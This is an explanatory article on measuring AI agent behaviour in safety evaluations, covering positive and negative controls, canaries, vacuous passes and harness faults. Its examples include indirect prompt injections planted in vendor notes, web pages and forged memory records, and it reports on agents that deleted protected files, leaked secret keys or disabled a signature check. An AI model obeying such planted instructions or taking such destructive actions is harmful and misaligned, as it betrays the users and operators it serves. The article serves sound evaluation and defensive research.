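# Controls, canaries and environment checks in behavioural evaluations of LLM agents

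## What a behavioural evaluation counts, and what a zero can mean

In a behavioural evaluation of an AI agent, researchers place the agent in a constructed setting, give it a job, and count how often it behaves in a particular way. The behaviour may be unwanted, such as breaking a company rule or obeying an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a document, or wanted, such as asking before deleting a file. Developers use the counts to compare models, test defences and support claims about how safely an agent behaves.

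Here, an agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by using tools in a loop. The model reads text, requests an action such as opening a file, receives the result as more text, and repeats this until it stops. The test world consists of the files, accounts, databases, tools and network around the agent. The harness is the software that builds the test world, runs the agent, records what happens and produces the score. Its scorer, which software testers call an oracle, decides whether a run shows the behaviour being evaluated.

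*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists three uses of the word "harness": scaffolding for ordinary software tests, a suite that evaluates a model or agent, and the layer that controls an agent while it works. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the last two the "evaluation harness" and the "agent harness". Only the evaluation harness produces the count. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the test world at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so the result can depend on which of the two the scorer reads.

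In many safety tests, the good result is that something does not happen. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity, counts a run as a pass if a planted malicious instruction does not succeed. This rule is reasonable, but an instruction can fail for many reasons other than the agent's good judgement.

### An invented office agent

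The running example from here on is an invented case. An agent does office work for a small company. It can read files, look up customers, send email and write to an access log. A policy file contains two rules: never email customer records outside the company, and log every customer lookup. An employee asks the agent to check a vendor's order list against the customer database and email her a summary. Among the vendor's papers, the evaluators have planted a note with an instruction to send customer records to an outside address.

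The harness runs this task 100 times. It reports 0 outside emails and 3 runs with a log entry.

Security researchers call the attack in the vendor note an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves an instruction in data that the model will read rather than addressing the model directly. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which a vendor checklist contains an invisible comment with instructions for the agent to fetch bank details and mail them out.

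The office agent appears to have resisted the note every time and ignored the logging rule 97 times, but either or both of these conclusions could be wrong.

### The channel, link by link

The channel is the path from the planted stimulus, through the agent's action, to the recorded count. For the vendor note, the channel has seven links, and a fault at any of them can produce the same 0.

1. The harness places the stimulus. If the setup script writes the vendor note to the wrong folder, the agent does its job in a world with no note in it. Shaw audited a benchmark whose harness never delivered most of its planted instructions.

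2. The agent reads the stimulus. This event is the exposure. The note may sit near the end of a long document when the file tool returns only the first pages, or the agent may finish the job from the order list and never open the note.

3. The act is possible. Suppose the mail server in the test world accepts company addresses only. The summary reaches the colleague, so email appears to work, yet every outside message fails. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent actually executes and leaves out proposed or blocked ones. As a measure of harm done, this makes sense. Under the same rule, though, an office agent that tries to leak records through the faulty server looks exactly like one that never tries. The obstacle can also lie in the model: Shaw tested a small open model that produced no valid tool call on any of ten trivial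 tasks, and reported its security as unmeasurable, since an agent that cannot act will rarely carry out an attack.

4. The agent chooses. This is the link that the evaluators want to learn about, and even here something else can pre-empt the agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, point out that one provider's content filter may reject a prompt that another provider's interface lets through. If a filter blocks every request that contains the vendor note, the model never gets to decide anything, and no email leaves.

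5. The harness records the act. It may save a copy of the mailbox a moment before the last messages arrive. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, leaves a run unresolved when the collection of evidence fails, unless other evidence has already established harm, because "missing evidence cannot establish safety".

6. The scorer fires. A scorer that searches message bodies for customer names will miss a spreadsheet in an attachment. Faults of this sort are common enough to show up in statistics: *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), an empirical study of machine-learning evaluation harnesses, found that 43.3% of the algorithmic-error issues it examined arose where the harness scores individual items. In one widely used harness, answer positions fixed in the code led to the silent misclassification of over 8,000 items.

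7. The harness reports the count. A summary script may pick up last week's results file, or enter a crashed run as a 0. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found the same faults in tools that use language models to search code for security holes. One tool skips a repository because its output folder already contains a results file; another turns an unparseable reply from the model into an empty result. The remedy proposed there is to make "not analyzed" a separate result from "clean".

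A little arithmetic shows why one bad link is enough. Let $p_1$ to $p_7$ be the probabilities that each link holds, given that the earlier ones did. Leaving aside emails that the agent might send outside without any prompting, the expected number of reported violations in 100 runs is

$$100 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6 \times p_7.$$

The evaluators want to measure $p_4$, the agent's readiness to obey the note. Suppose it is 0.4. If every other link works, the harness would report about 40 outside emails. But if the file tool never returns the note, $p_2$ is 0 and the harness reports none.

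Extra runs do not help with a fault of this kind, because the setup script produces the same error every time. Stricter scores do not help either. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that an ordinary request would cross a safety boundary, reports the share of tasks on which all five attempts contain no violation. An agent that occasionally commits violations would find it hard to score well on this measure, but an agent would score perfectly if the channel it needed to commit a violation did not work.

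### When the agent looks worse than it is

The 3 log entries raise the same problem, except that a broken link now lowers the agent's score instead of raising it, because the logging rule requires an action and the evaluators count how often the agent takes it. The agent's rule-following rate, the share of runs in which it does what a rule requires, appears to be 3%.

The policy file may never have loaded, in which case the agent had no logging rule to follow, and the 3 entries came from runs in which it noticed a log tool and used it unasked. Or the agent may have tried to write an entry in 90 runs, and the tool replied "OK" each time but saved only 3. A single fault could even produce both headline numbers. If the setup script copies the vendor's order list but no other files, both the note and the policy are missing. The evaluators would then describe the agent as wary of strangers and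 careless about rules without having tested either trait.

A rule-following rate therefore depends partly on how the rules reach the agent. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) studies agents that handle cases under a bank's policy manual. It defines two arrangements, in which the harness either pastes the whole manual into the agent's context or gives the agent a search tool to consult it. All the reported results come from the pasted version. With the search tool, a low score could mean that the agent disobeyed the rules, didn't search for them, or ran a search that returned nothing, and the score alone would not distinguish these cases.

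Faults in the test setup have lowered models' scores in real evaluations. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a formatting bug removed the answer options from a multiple-choice test of social bias. The test rewards a model for choosing "unknown" when the text does not settle the question, which the models could not do because they never saw that option. An earlier report had declared another model incapable of using tools because it failed every legitimate task. When Shaw re-examined that model under a corrected harness, it made valid calls on ten out of ten simple tasks. The files and records that the earlier tasks referred to had not existed in the test world. According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results, and then 95% after researchers fixed grading and task faults and moved the model to a less restrictive agent harness.

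A fault in an evaluation can produce false violations as well as hide real ones. A team that assumes faults only hide violations will mislabel a sound agent as disobedient, and may then spend months training it to follow a rule it never saw.

### The vacuous pass

A vacuous pass is one that occurs only because the thing being tested never happened or could not be observed. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which models write the software that runs coding agents. One test checks that the file-reading tool does not follow a link out of the permitted workspace. The test passes if the contents of the outside file do not appear in what the software sends to the model, so a tool that cannot read any file also passes.

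*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the idea that a property can hold for the wrong reason to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues in formal verification, the mathematical checking of hardware and software designs. For example, a system that never receives a request satisfies the rule "every request gets an answer". Written policies can also hold only because they apply to nothing. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses meant to deny access and found that 12 covered no requests. One restricted "Registered Private Receivers" in a data set whose 16 private receivers were all unregistered. All 12 clauses had passed a soundness check, which tested only whether a clause wrongly blocked a permitted request.

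Agent benchmarks have awarded many vacuous passes. The airline section of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes some deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned nothing succeeded on 38% of the tasks in this section, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some benchmarks now guard against vacuous passes by requiring useful work as well as safe behaviour. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, a run succeeds only if the agent completes the original task and passes the added safety checks. That rule would catch an idle office agent but not a missing vendor note, since the agent could still email its colleague a good summary.

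Such faults can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing crashes. Shaw distinguishes a scenario that merely runs from one in which the quantity of interest can be observed, but both produce logs, transcripts and believable percentages. Besides the missing answer options, *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a second bug, in which a scorer that searched for single capital letters took the pronoun "I" for an answer. Both false results had a plausible explanation, and nobody would have caught them without reading the raw prompts and replies.

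A zero on a safety test is also easy to accept without checking, because it is often the result engineers hoped for. They do tend to look for a bug when a capability score is 0%, and Anthropic's guide advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model. Researchers who expect faulty measurements can still produce them. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, set out to study vacuous passes in a program that verifies evidence, and seven times found his own measuring tools reporting success while they measured nothing. Hill's general point is that "nothing bad was found" is informative only once someone has shown that the detector can fire.

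Evaluators can show this in several ways, each suited to different parts of the channel. A positive control, in which evaluators deliberately make the behaviour occur, shows that the harness can report something other than zero. A negative control, in which the behaviour cannot or should not occur, shows that the harness does not report violations that it created itself. A pre-flight check stops the run if an assertion about the test world is false, which shows that the note, the policy file and the tools were in place before the agent started. A canary, a harmless and unique marker in the planted content, shows how far that content travelled, for example whether it reached the text that the model received. Testing the scorer on runs whose correct verdict is known shows whether it can distinguish a leaked customer record from an ordinary email.

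## Positive controls: cases that must give a nonzero result

A positive control, or sensitivity control, is the most direct way to test whether a harness can report a violation. The evaluators decide beforehand what the harness must report, then make the behaviour occur. If the harness reports zero, something in the harness or the test world is broken, and zeros in the real runs are not evidence that the behaviour was absent.

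For the office agent, a ten-line program could replace the model, call the mail tool and send a customer list to an outside address. The harness should report one outside email. If it reports none, a count of zero for the model is not evidence that the model resisted the vendor's note.

A positive control sets the fourth link of the channel, the agent's choice, at or near 1. For a control that passes through all the other links, the expected count in 100 runs is

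$$100 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_5 \times p_6 \times p_7.$$

A count near 100 means the other links work, and a count of 0 means at least one of them does not. But many controls bypass some links, so evaluators need to know which links a given control tests.

A negative control works the other way round: the behaviour should not occur, and the harness must report none.

A baseline is the ordinary test without the stimulus, or without the part of it under study, and evaluators do not know its result in advance. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested file-management agents that had a tool for deleting all files. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the tool in every trial when the agent's memory held a forged record with a claim of special authority and a call for a purge. When Leong kept the purge record but removed the claim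 of authority, the rates fell to 0%, 36% and 62%, respectively. These baselines show how much the claim of authority added for each model. A rate of 62% in a negative control would instead indicate a problem.

A capability test measures whether an agent can perform a task. The result isn't known in advance, and a failure may be due to the agent or the harness. Shaw corrected the false belief that one model couldn't use tools; the model had failed its tasks in a faulty test environment. A positive control avoids this ambiguity if it uses something that is certain to be able to perform the act.

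### Drug trials and chip designs

Laboratories have long used positive controls. A technician who tests blood samples for a virus includes one sample with the virus added. If that sample tests negative, the technician discards the whole batch because the reagents may have spoiled.

Clinical researchers face a problem similar to that of safety evaluations, because some drug trials succeed by finding no difference. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Suppose a company compares a new drug with an established one and patients in both groups do equally well. The new drug may be as good as the old one, or neither drug may have worked in that trial. Finding a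 difference would have demonstrated the trial's assay sensitivity, but a trial that finds none usually contains no such proof. One remedy is to add a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

When a trial has no placebo group, ICH asks for evidence that similar trials in the past regularly separated effective treatments from ineffective ones, and assurance that nothing in the conduct of the new trial undermined this ability. The evidence can be hard to provide even for drugs that certainly work. Antidepressants, for example, do not regularly outperform a placebo in well-controlled trials. Evaluators who use last month's positive control similarly rely on past evidence. Their harness detected a leak then, but the mail tool, the prompt or the model may have changed since.

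Engineers who verify chip designs found the same weakness in their own passing results. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. Their method also looks for what they called an interesting witness. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example of a rule that a grant must follow every request. An interesting witness for this rule is a run of the system that obeys it and contains a request, which shows the engineer a case where the rule applied.

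*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, later reported studies finding that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Similarly, when an agent is tested on email, it does no harm if a refund rule in the company policy never comes into play. But if the planted note never comes into play, the test does not serve its purpose.

### Doc2Harness

The Doc2Harness benchmark applies positive controls systematically to software for AI agents. Ge and colleagues asked nineteen language models to write a complete agent harness. Each model received a skeleton of about seventy lines and a description of the required behaviour, which the researchers had compiled from the user manuals of twelve existing harnesses. They then ran the finished software through 328 test cases.

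In these tests, a scripted mock model sends the software prewritten replies, such as a request to read a particular file, so every harness receives the same replies. Each test case runs in its own container and checks for an effect in one of four places: the requests the software sends to the model, the files on disk, the process's exit code, or the command's output.

The path-escape test is the one that a broken read tool can pass vacuously. The mock model asks the read tool to open a symlink (a file that points to another file) whose target is outside the workspace. To rule out vacuous passes, Ge and colleagues add controls to the test. Each control keeps the scenario and the prepared files but changes the input, or the way of reaching it, so that the rule under test no longer forbids the access. It then asserts an outcome that must occur if the test could have detected the forbidden effect.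 They use three classes of control.

A channel control checks that a result can reach the place where the test looks for it. The mock model asks the read tool for an ordinary file, and the contents must turn up in the requests to the model. If they do not, the software never puts file contents there, and the absence of the outside file's contents proves nothing. (Ge and colleagues use "channel" for each of the four places, a narrower sense than the whole path from stimulus to count.)

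A same-form control keeps the suspicious input and changes the route. The mock model opens the same symlink through the bash tool, which runs shell commands and is exempt from the path-escape rule. This must return the contents of the outside file. If it doesn't, the access fails even when no rule forbids it, so the read tool's failure is no evidence that it blocked anything.

A reverse control keeps the route and replaces the input with a permitted one of the same kind. For the path-escape test, the mock model uses the read tool on a symlink that points to a file inside the workspace, and the file's contents must appear in the requests to the model. If they do not, the software may be rejecting every symlink, including those that people use in normal work. It would then have passed the path-escape test without detecting that the link led outside the workspace. The reverse control also fails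 if the read tool is broken or its output does not reach the model, so the path-escape test needs no separate channel control.

When a control fails, every test that depends on it counts as a failure, whatever its own result. Of the 328 test cases, 130 have at least one control (114 have one, 15 have two and one has three). The most widely used control confirms that a symlink to an outside file is readable, and six tests depend on it. Two other controls are used by five tests each. One confirms that the software can read a chosen range of a file, and the other confirms that a search returns a hit. Coverage is highest for file operations and permissions, where many requirements are prohibitions. A harness earns no points for passing a control.

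Ge and colleagues test the software, with a script in place of the model. An agent evaluation instead tests the model, using software that the evaluators supply, but all three kinds of control have counterparts there. In the example of the vendor's note, the evaluators would run a channel control by sending a harmless email to an outside address and looking for it in the mailbox that the scorer reads. For a same-form control, a script would send the customer records that the note demands. For a reverse control, the evaluators could replace the malicious instruction with an innocent one, such as a request to quote the order number in the summary. If the agent ignores this as well, it probably did not resist the attack by recognising it as one, and may ignore anything written in a vendor's papers.

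Doc2Harness treats a failed control as a fail, which is fair because a read tool that cannot read is a defect in the product under test. In the office example, a broken mail server is the evaluators' fault, so the run should be recorded as "no result" rather than as safe or unsafe. A control that uses a real model also needs repeated runs and a count of the results, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, unlike that of the script in Doc2Harness.

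### Four ways to make the behaviour occur

A positive control in an agent evaluation needs something to commit the violation that the harness must detect. This can be a script, the tested model instructed to commit it, another model known to be susceptible, or a model trained for the purpose. These controls cover different parts of the channel.

| What performs the act | Links it exercises | Links it skips or changes |
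|---|---|---|
| A scripted agent | The act is possible, recording, scoring, reporting; also placement, if the script takes its orders from the planted note | The choice; how the model receives text and writes tool calls |
| The same model, told to do it | The act is possible, recording, scoring, reporting; also placement and reading, if the order comes by the same route as the stimulus | The choice, since the model now has permission |
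| A model known to be susceptible | All seven, for that model | The tested model's own reading, tool use and content filter |
| A model trained to do it | All seven, for an altered copy | The choice, which the training has shifted |

A scripted agent costs little to run, gives repeatable results and never refuses, so evaluators can run it after every change to the harness. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) describes a harness with a mock backend of this sort, used only to validate the software. But a scripted agent can miss problems that affect real models. In the paper's pilot runs, the controller accepted only tool requests in a fixed JSON format, and failures at this interface dominated the results under several conditions. A script that writes perfect JSON would not have revealed the problem. The researchers used a more forgiving controller for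 the full experiment.

Researchers can also script only the violation and leave the agent in place. In one stress test, *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), which tests controls on agents that develop trading strategies, replaces a candidate with another one after approval to see whether the authorisation check detects the swap. In a different test, the agent itself chose whether to start building a data set before its plan had passed review, and it did so in 22 of 30 cases. The researchers also sent the enforcement mechanism two properly authorised calls to show that it does not block everything. Both went through, and the researchers report them separately from the agent's 30 choices.

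Evaluators need to keep control data separate from real data, because a control run produces the kind of data they hope to see. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) describes a proposed dry run that would have generated artificial token counts set to the expected result. The analysis script would have read these counts as real data.

A control that tells the tested model to perform the act checks much that a scripted control leaves out. Leong calls this an authorised-action ceiling. In one experiment, eight models received forged records meant to make them delete a protected directory, and separately received authorised deletion requests. Leong built two versions of the conversation, one ending with tool output and the other with a user message. The results below are for five of the models and one of the four sets of attack prompts.

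| Model | Deletions under attack, tool output last | Deletions under attack, user message last | Authorised deletions, tool output last | Authorised deletions, user message last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.8% | 68.4% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 28.8% | 5.2% | 43 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 0.0% | 39 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
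| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview both had an attack rate of 0%, but GPT-4.1's is better evidence of resistance. GPT-4.1 carried out every authorised deletion, so it could have obeyed the forged record as well. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview carried out none when the conversation ended with tool output, and Leong writes that its 0% in that arrangement "carries no information about resistance". In the other arrangement it carried out about half of the authorised deletions, so its 0% there is some evidence of resistance.

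Leong picked these eight models after seeing earlier results and reached them through a gateway that did not verify which model answered, so the figures are unreliable evidence about the named products, though the reasoning does not depend on the names. The ceiling is partly a positive control and partly a capability test, since nobody could guarantee that a model would act on an authorised request. A count of 0 of 50 at the ceiling could come from a fault in the set-up or from a trait of the model, and either would make the zero under attack uninformative.

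An instructed control tests more of the channel when the instruction arrives by the same route as the attack. In another of Leong's experiments, the agent's memory held a casual request from a colleague, who gave a reason for the deletion but claimed no authority. All ten models acted on it, each in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials. They included two Claude models that had deleted nothing in response to the forged record. Their zeros therefore did not come from an inability to read the memory or use the tool, although the two sets of trials were run three days apart.

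A susceptible model can serve as a positive control without special instructions, so the rest of the test can stay as it is. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used the small open model qwen2.5:7b for an agent that summarises web pages. Hidden text in a page told the agent to send the user's secret key to an attacker's server, which received data in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). Without any defence, the secret got out in all 30 runs of one configuration. With a list of permitted web domains, it got out in none, although the agent tried to send it every time. A resistant agent would have leaked nothing with or without the list, so the researchers could not have told whether the list worked.

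Testing a harness with a susceptible model can miss problems that appear only with another model, as Leong's figures show. GPT-4.1-nano obeyed the forged records in 25.6% to 80.4% of runs across all combinations of prompts and conversation format, which shows that the attack, the tool and the scorer could together produce a nonzero count. But Gemini-3-Flash-Preview carried out no authorised deletions when the conversation ended with tool output, which the control on GPT-4.1-nano would not have revealed.

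A model's susceptibility can also disappear when the details change. In one combination, 28.8% of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded, but in three others none did. Evaluators who chose it as their susceptible model because of the first figure might get a zero even from a working harness. As with antidepressants, an effect that is real but unreliable makes a poor control, so evaluators should choose a model on which the attacks nearly always succeed, and check that they still do.

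The remaining option is to train the behaviour into a copy of the tested model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples in which an assistant obeys instructions in vendor documents. Alignment researchers call a model with a flaw trained into it on purpose a model organism. The copy can usually read as much text as the original and writes tool calls in the same way, which removes the main objection to using a different, susceptible model. But only people who can fine-tune the tested model can make one, and training can produce a cruder behaviour than the one the evaluators fear. For example, a copy that has learned to paste customer lists into the body of an email will set off a scorer that would miss a list sent as an attachment. Evaluators should also confirm outside the harness that the copy learned the behaviour, because otherwise a zero could mean only that the training failed.

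### Controls for the two office counts

The harness reported 0 outside emails and 3 runs with a log entry. Both numbers need a positive control.

For the emails, the evaluators can begin with a script that opens the vendor's note with the agent's own file tool, finds the outside address there, looks up some customers and mails their records to that address. In ten runs, the harness should report ten outside emails. It is important that the script takes the address from the note. If the address were written into the script, the control would pass even when the set-up had copied the note to the wrong folder. A pass clears the delivery of the file, the mail server, the copy of the mailbox, the scorer and the summary, at least for messages like the one that the script sent. (Messages in other forms call for separate tests of the scorer, with known answers.)

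The second control uses the real agent and changes only the employee's request, which gains one sentence. It says that the vendor's papers contain a request for customer records, that the company has approved this request, and that the agent should carry it out. The sentence mentions approval because the policy forbids such emails and a well-behaved agent might otherwise refuse to send them. The harness in this example counts every outside email that contains customer records, approved or not, so its count must include the approved ones. If the scorer excluded approved emails, it would correctly report none, and the evaluators would also need to change the policy file.

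If the harness reports 19 outside emails in 20 runs of this second control, the agent can find the note, read it and follow its instructions, and the harness can detect the result. A fault in the set-up is then a much less likely explanation for the original 0. If the harness reports 0 while the script scores ten out of ten, the problem is probably between the test world and the model. The file tool may give the agent only part of the note, a content filter may reject the text, or the agent may refuse despite the approval.

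For the log entries, the positive control must produce the wanted act, which is writing an entry. A script looks up one customer in each of ten runs and writes a log entry each time, and the harness should report an entry in all ten. This would expose the tool that answers "OK" but saves almost nothing. If the script passes, the evaluators can repeat the real task with the logging rule in the employee's message as well as in the policy file. If the agent now writes an entry in 97 of 100 runs, it can clearly use the log. The original 3 must then mean either that the policy file did not reach the agent or that the agent read the rule there and gave it little weight. A positive control cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

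To help explain the 3 entries, the evaluators run a baseline: the same task with the logging rule deleted. If about 3 runs in 100 still contain an entry, the agent was probably logging an occasional lookup on its own initiative, and the written rule had no visible effect.

### One difference at a time

Each of these controls is a copy of the real test with one thing changed. Suppose the evaluators instead write a new half-page vendor document for their control, with the instruction in the middle, and the control passes. In the real test, the instruction is at the end of a twelve-page document, and the file tool returns only the first ten pages. The control shows that an instruction in the short document reaches the agent, but not that the instruction in the real test does.

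In clinical trials, ICH likewise wants the test and control groups to be alike in everything that could influence the outcome except the treatment. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) reports an agent experiment with this structure. Coding agents received a routine request to add a timeout and a line of logging to a software pipeline. In one arm, the project's README contained an extra paragraph, and in all 20 runs the agents' changes left a signature check unable to stop bad deliveries. In the matched control without the paragraph, this happened in none of 20 runs. The two arms differed only in the paragraph, so it must have caused the difference. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.77 to 1. In a second control, the pipeline was unreliable and the agents were asked to get it working. The signature check stayed intact in every run, so pressure to fix a faulty pipeline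 was not enough on its own to produce the behaviour.

Leong made a similar comparison with four versions of a memory record. In every version, the system prompt allowed the agent only to read files, and the user asked for a deletion. A record that claimed temporarily elevated permissions led to deletions in 53 of 150 trials. There were no deletions with an equally long record that gave a practical reason for the deletion, a record that forbade it, or an empty memory. If Leong had compared the claim of permission only with the empty memory, the 53 deletions could have come from the presence of any long note that favoured deletion.

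When a control fails, the evaluators know that something is wrong, but not where. If a script should have produced ten outside emails and the evaluation counts none, the note may have been missing, the mail server may have been closed, the mailbox may have been copied too early, the scorer may have failed to detect the emails, or the results file may have been old. Leong's figures for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview are similarly hard to interpret. Its authorised deletions rose from 0 to 26 of 50 when the conversation ended with a user message, but the two arrangements also differed in the number of turns, the format of the planted text and the wording of the final request, so any of these may have caused the rise.

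Further controls can help locate the fault if each one again changes only one thing. The evaluators might write the outside address into their script so that it no longer needs the note. If the harness then reports ten emails, the fault is in the delivery of the note. If it still reports none, they can bypass the mail server by putting a finished message directly into the saved mailbox, then test the later steps in the same way.

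A positive control can work for some models and fail for others, in which case a zero is informative only for the models where the control worked. Leong shifted the internal activations of seven open models in a direction associated with the source of a text, to test whether this changed how often they mentioned the deletion tool. It made no difference in 1,895 trials. As a positive control, Leong shifted the activations in a direction associated with refusing, which should have made the models phrase fewer replies as refusals. This worked on only two of the seven models. For the other five, the zero result may mean only that the method was too weak to change anything.

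### Negative controls

A positive control does not test for false alarms, because a scorer that called every run a violation would pass it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) explains, for an experiment on code generation, that negative controls exist so that the measuring apparatus cannot produce a positive result by itself.

Lan and colleagues ran their web-page agent 120 times on benign pages, with no hidden instructions, and the attacker's server received no requests. This result would be worthless if the server had been down, but the server recorded requests in 423 of the 480 attack runs, so it could detect leaks. The benign runs also showed that it did not record leaks when none had happened.

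Lan and colleagues conclude that leaks occur only when an injection succeeds, which is a little too strong a claim for 120 runs with one small model. The benign pages probably did not contain the attacker's address, which would make the control easy to pass, because an agent can hardly send data to an address it has not seen. A stricter control would include the address on the page as an ordinary contact link and omit only the instruction. For the office agent, this would mean a vendor's note with the same outside address in its letterhead and no request for customer records. If the harness then reported an outside email, either the agent sent it by mistake or the scorer was wrong, and the evaluators would have to read the transcript to find out which.

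Negative controls sometimes fail, which can change the meaning of the main result. Leong gave ten models a neutral maintenance note that asked for nothing. Eight of them never deleted anything in response, but GPT-4.1-mini called the deletion tool in 84 of 150 trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 79. Both called it in all 150 trials with the forged record. Much of their apparent obedience to the forgery was therefore a readiness to delete files regardless of the note's content.

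The same neutral note also served as a control for a measure on which the models looked better. Leong asked the models to check the record in their memory, and two other models judged whether each reply treated the record as untrustworthy. The judges found that Claude-Sonnet-4-6 distrusted the forged record in all 150 trials, but they found that it distrusted the neutral note in all 150 trials too, so its perfect score does not show that it could tell a forged record from a harmless one.

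## Checking the test world before the agent starts

Controls reveal a fault only after someone has run them, and they often leave its location unclear. Evaluators can find many faults sooner with pre-flight checks. Each is an executable assertion about the test world, and if it is false, the harness stops before the agent starts and produces no score. For the vendor's note, an assertion might open the file and look for the outside address:

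`assert "records@outside.example" in read_file("vendor/note.txt")`

Such checks can also cover scenarios that controls miss. A benchmark may contain fifty attacks, each with its own documents and accounts. If evaluators build a positive control for only one, they learn little about whether the harness delivered the other forty-nine. An assertion takes so little effort to run that the harness can apply it to all fifty.

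### Shaw's audit of a prompt-injection benchmark

Shaw examined one benchmark for indirect prompt injection, together with its harness, and found four defects. Each produced a believable number.

The harness was supposed to plant each malicious instruction in the location described by a "data source" field. The field held free text, but the code recognised only four fixed strings. For any other value, it planted nothing and gave no warning. The program that generated the scenarios was not restricted to those strings, so 39 of the 43 instructions never entered the test world. (The paper gives 38 at one point, but its count of 4 delivered agrees with 39.) In those runs, the agent worked with the shared test world's default content, and the harness still counted each run as an attack. According to Shaw, the published results therefore described one static instruction repeated dozens of times,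 instead of the varied attacks in the benchmark's paper.

A second defect was in the scoring. The harness recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever it used the tool for. One of these tools ran database queries, which many of the ordinary tasks also required, so an agent that ignored the malicious instruction and looked up a vendor for its user could count as compromised. Shaw scored the saved records of 258 attack runs twice, first by tool name alone and then also checking the arguments, such as the address an email went to. The number of runs counted as successful attacks fell from 56 (21.7%) to 3 (1.2%).

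The false-rejection rate, meant to measure how often a defence blocks legitimate work, was also wrong. All the scenarios shared a handful of emails and files and one database table, and many of the things the tasks mentioned were missing from them. When an agent asked for a missing file, the task failed and the harness counted the failure as a rejection by the defence. It did the same when a model could not produce a tool call at all. The error was visible in the results, because the rate was high even for an agent with no defence, where nothing could reject a call. In Shaw's own 282 runs without attacks, separating these failures from real rejections lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

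Finally, the harness kept only overall percentages, so the benchmark's significance tests used counts reconstructed from rounded figures. Without a record of tool calls and outputs, nobody could recheck a figure or see the other defects in the published results. Shaw found those defects by comparing the source code with the data.

The largest correction concerned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The old harness counted 62.8% of attacks on the model as successful, while Shaw's corrected harness counted 0 of 43. In 41 of the 43, the model called the tool that returned the planted instruction, and it completed the ordinary part of the task in 72% of the attack scenarios. The zero is therefore not due to the model never seeing the planted instructions or being unable to do the tasks.

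Shaw claims only that "the reported vulnerability does not survive a valid harness", not that the model is safe. Most of the old runs exposed the model to a crude default instruction, while the new ones used subtler instructions that took several steps to carry out. Llama might still obey a cruder instruction, or one that an attacker had optimised. Because the attacks changed, we also can't tell how much of the fall from 62.8% to 0 came from the scoring and how much from the delivery.

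The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers one benchmark. Shaw leaves the frequency of these defects in other benchmarks to later work. Most of the faults made agents look more dangerous, or defences more obstructive, than they were. With a correct scorer, the same failure to deliver the instructions could easily have produced the opposite error, a low attack rate because most of the attacks never happened. In this benchmark, the scorer hid that failure by counting ordinary database queries as attacks. The harness therefore reported many violations even where it had planted nothing, and anyone who checked only for a nonzero count would have thought it was working.

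### Four feasibility checks

Every scenario in the audited benchmark ran, but that shows only that they were schema-valid, Shaw's term for scenarios whose files the harness can parse. A measurement-valid scenario must also make the quantity of interest observable. The planted instruction has to reach the agent, the test world has to contain what the ordinary task needs, and the success condition has to be triggered by the attacker's act and not by legitimate work. To test for this, the corrected harness runs four feasibility checks on each scenario when it loads a set, and it rejects the whole set if any scenario fails a check.

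- **The instruction has a real address.** Each scenario gives the location as a file path, a position in the mailbox, or a table and column. If nothing exists there, the harness stops. A check like this would have caught the 39 missing instructions.
- **The attacker's goal can occur.** The success condition specifies a tool and the arguments that count as an attack. If the agent has no such tool, or the condition refers to a column that no table contains, the condition can never be true and the attack rate is zero by construction.
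- **The ordinary task leads to the instruction.** If the office agent's job involved only the order list, a malicious note in the staff holiday calendar would be out of its way. The harness rejects an instruction in a document that the task gives the agent no reason to read.
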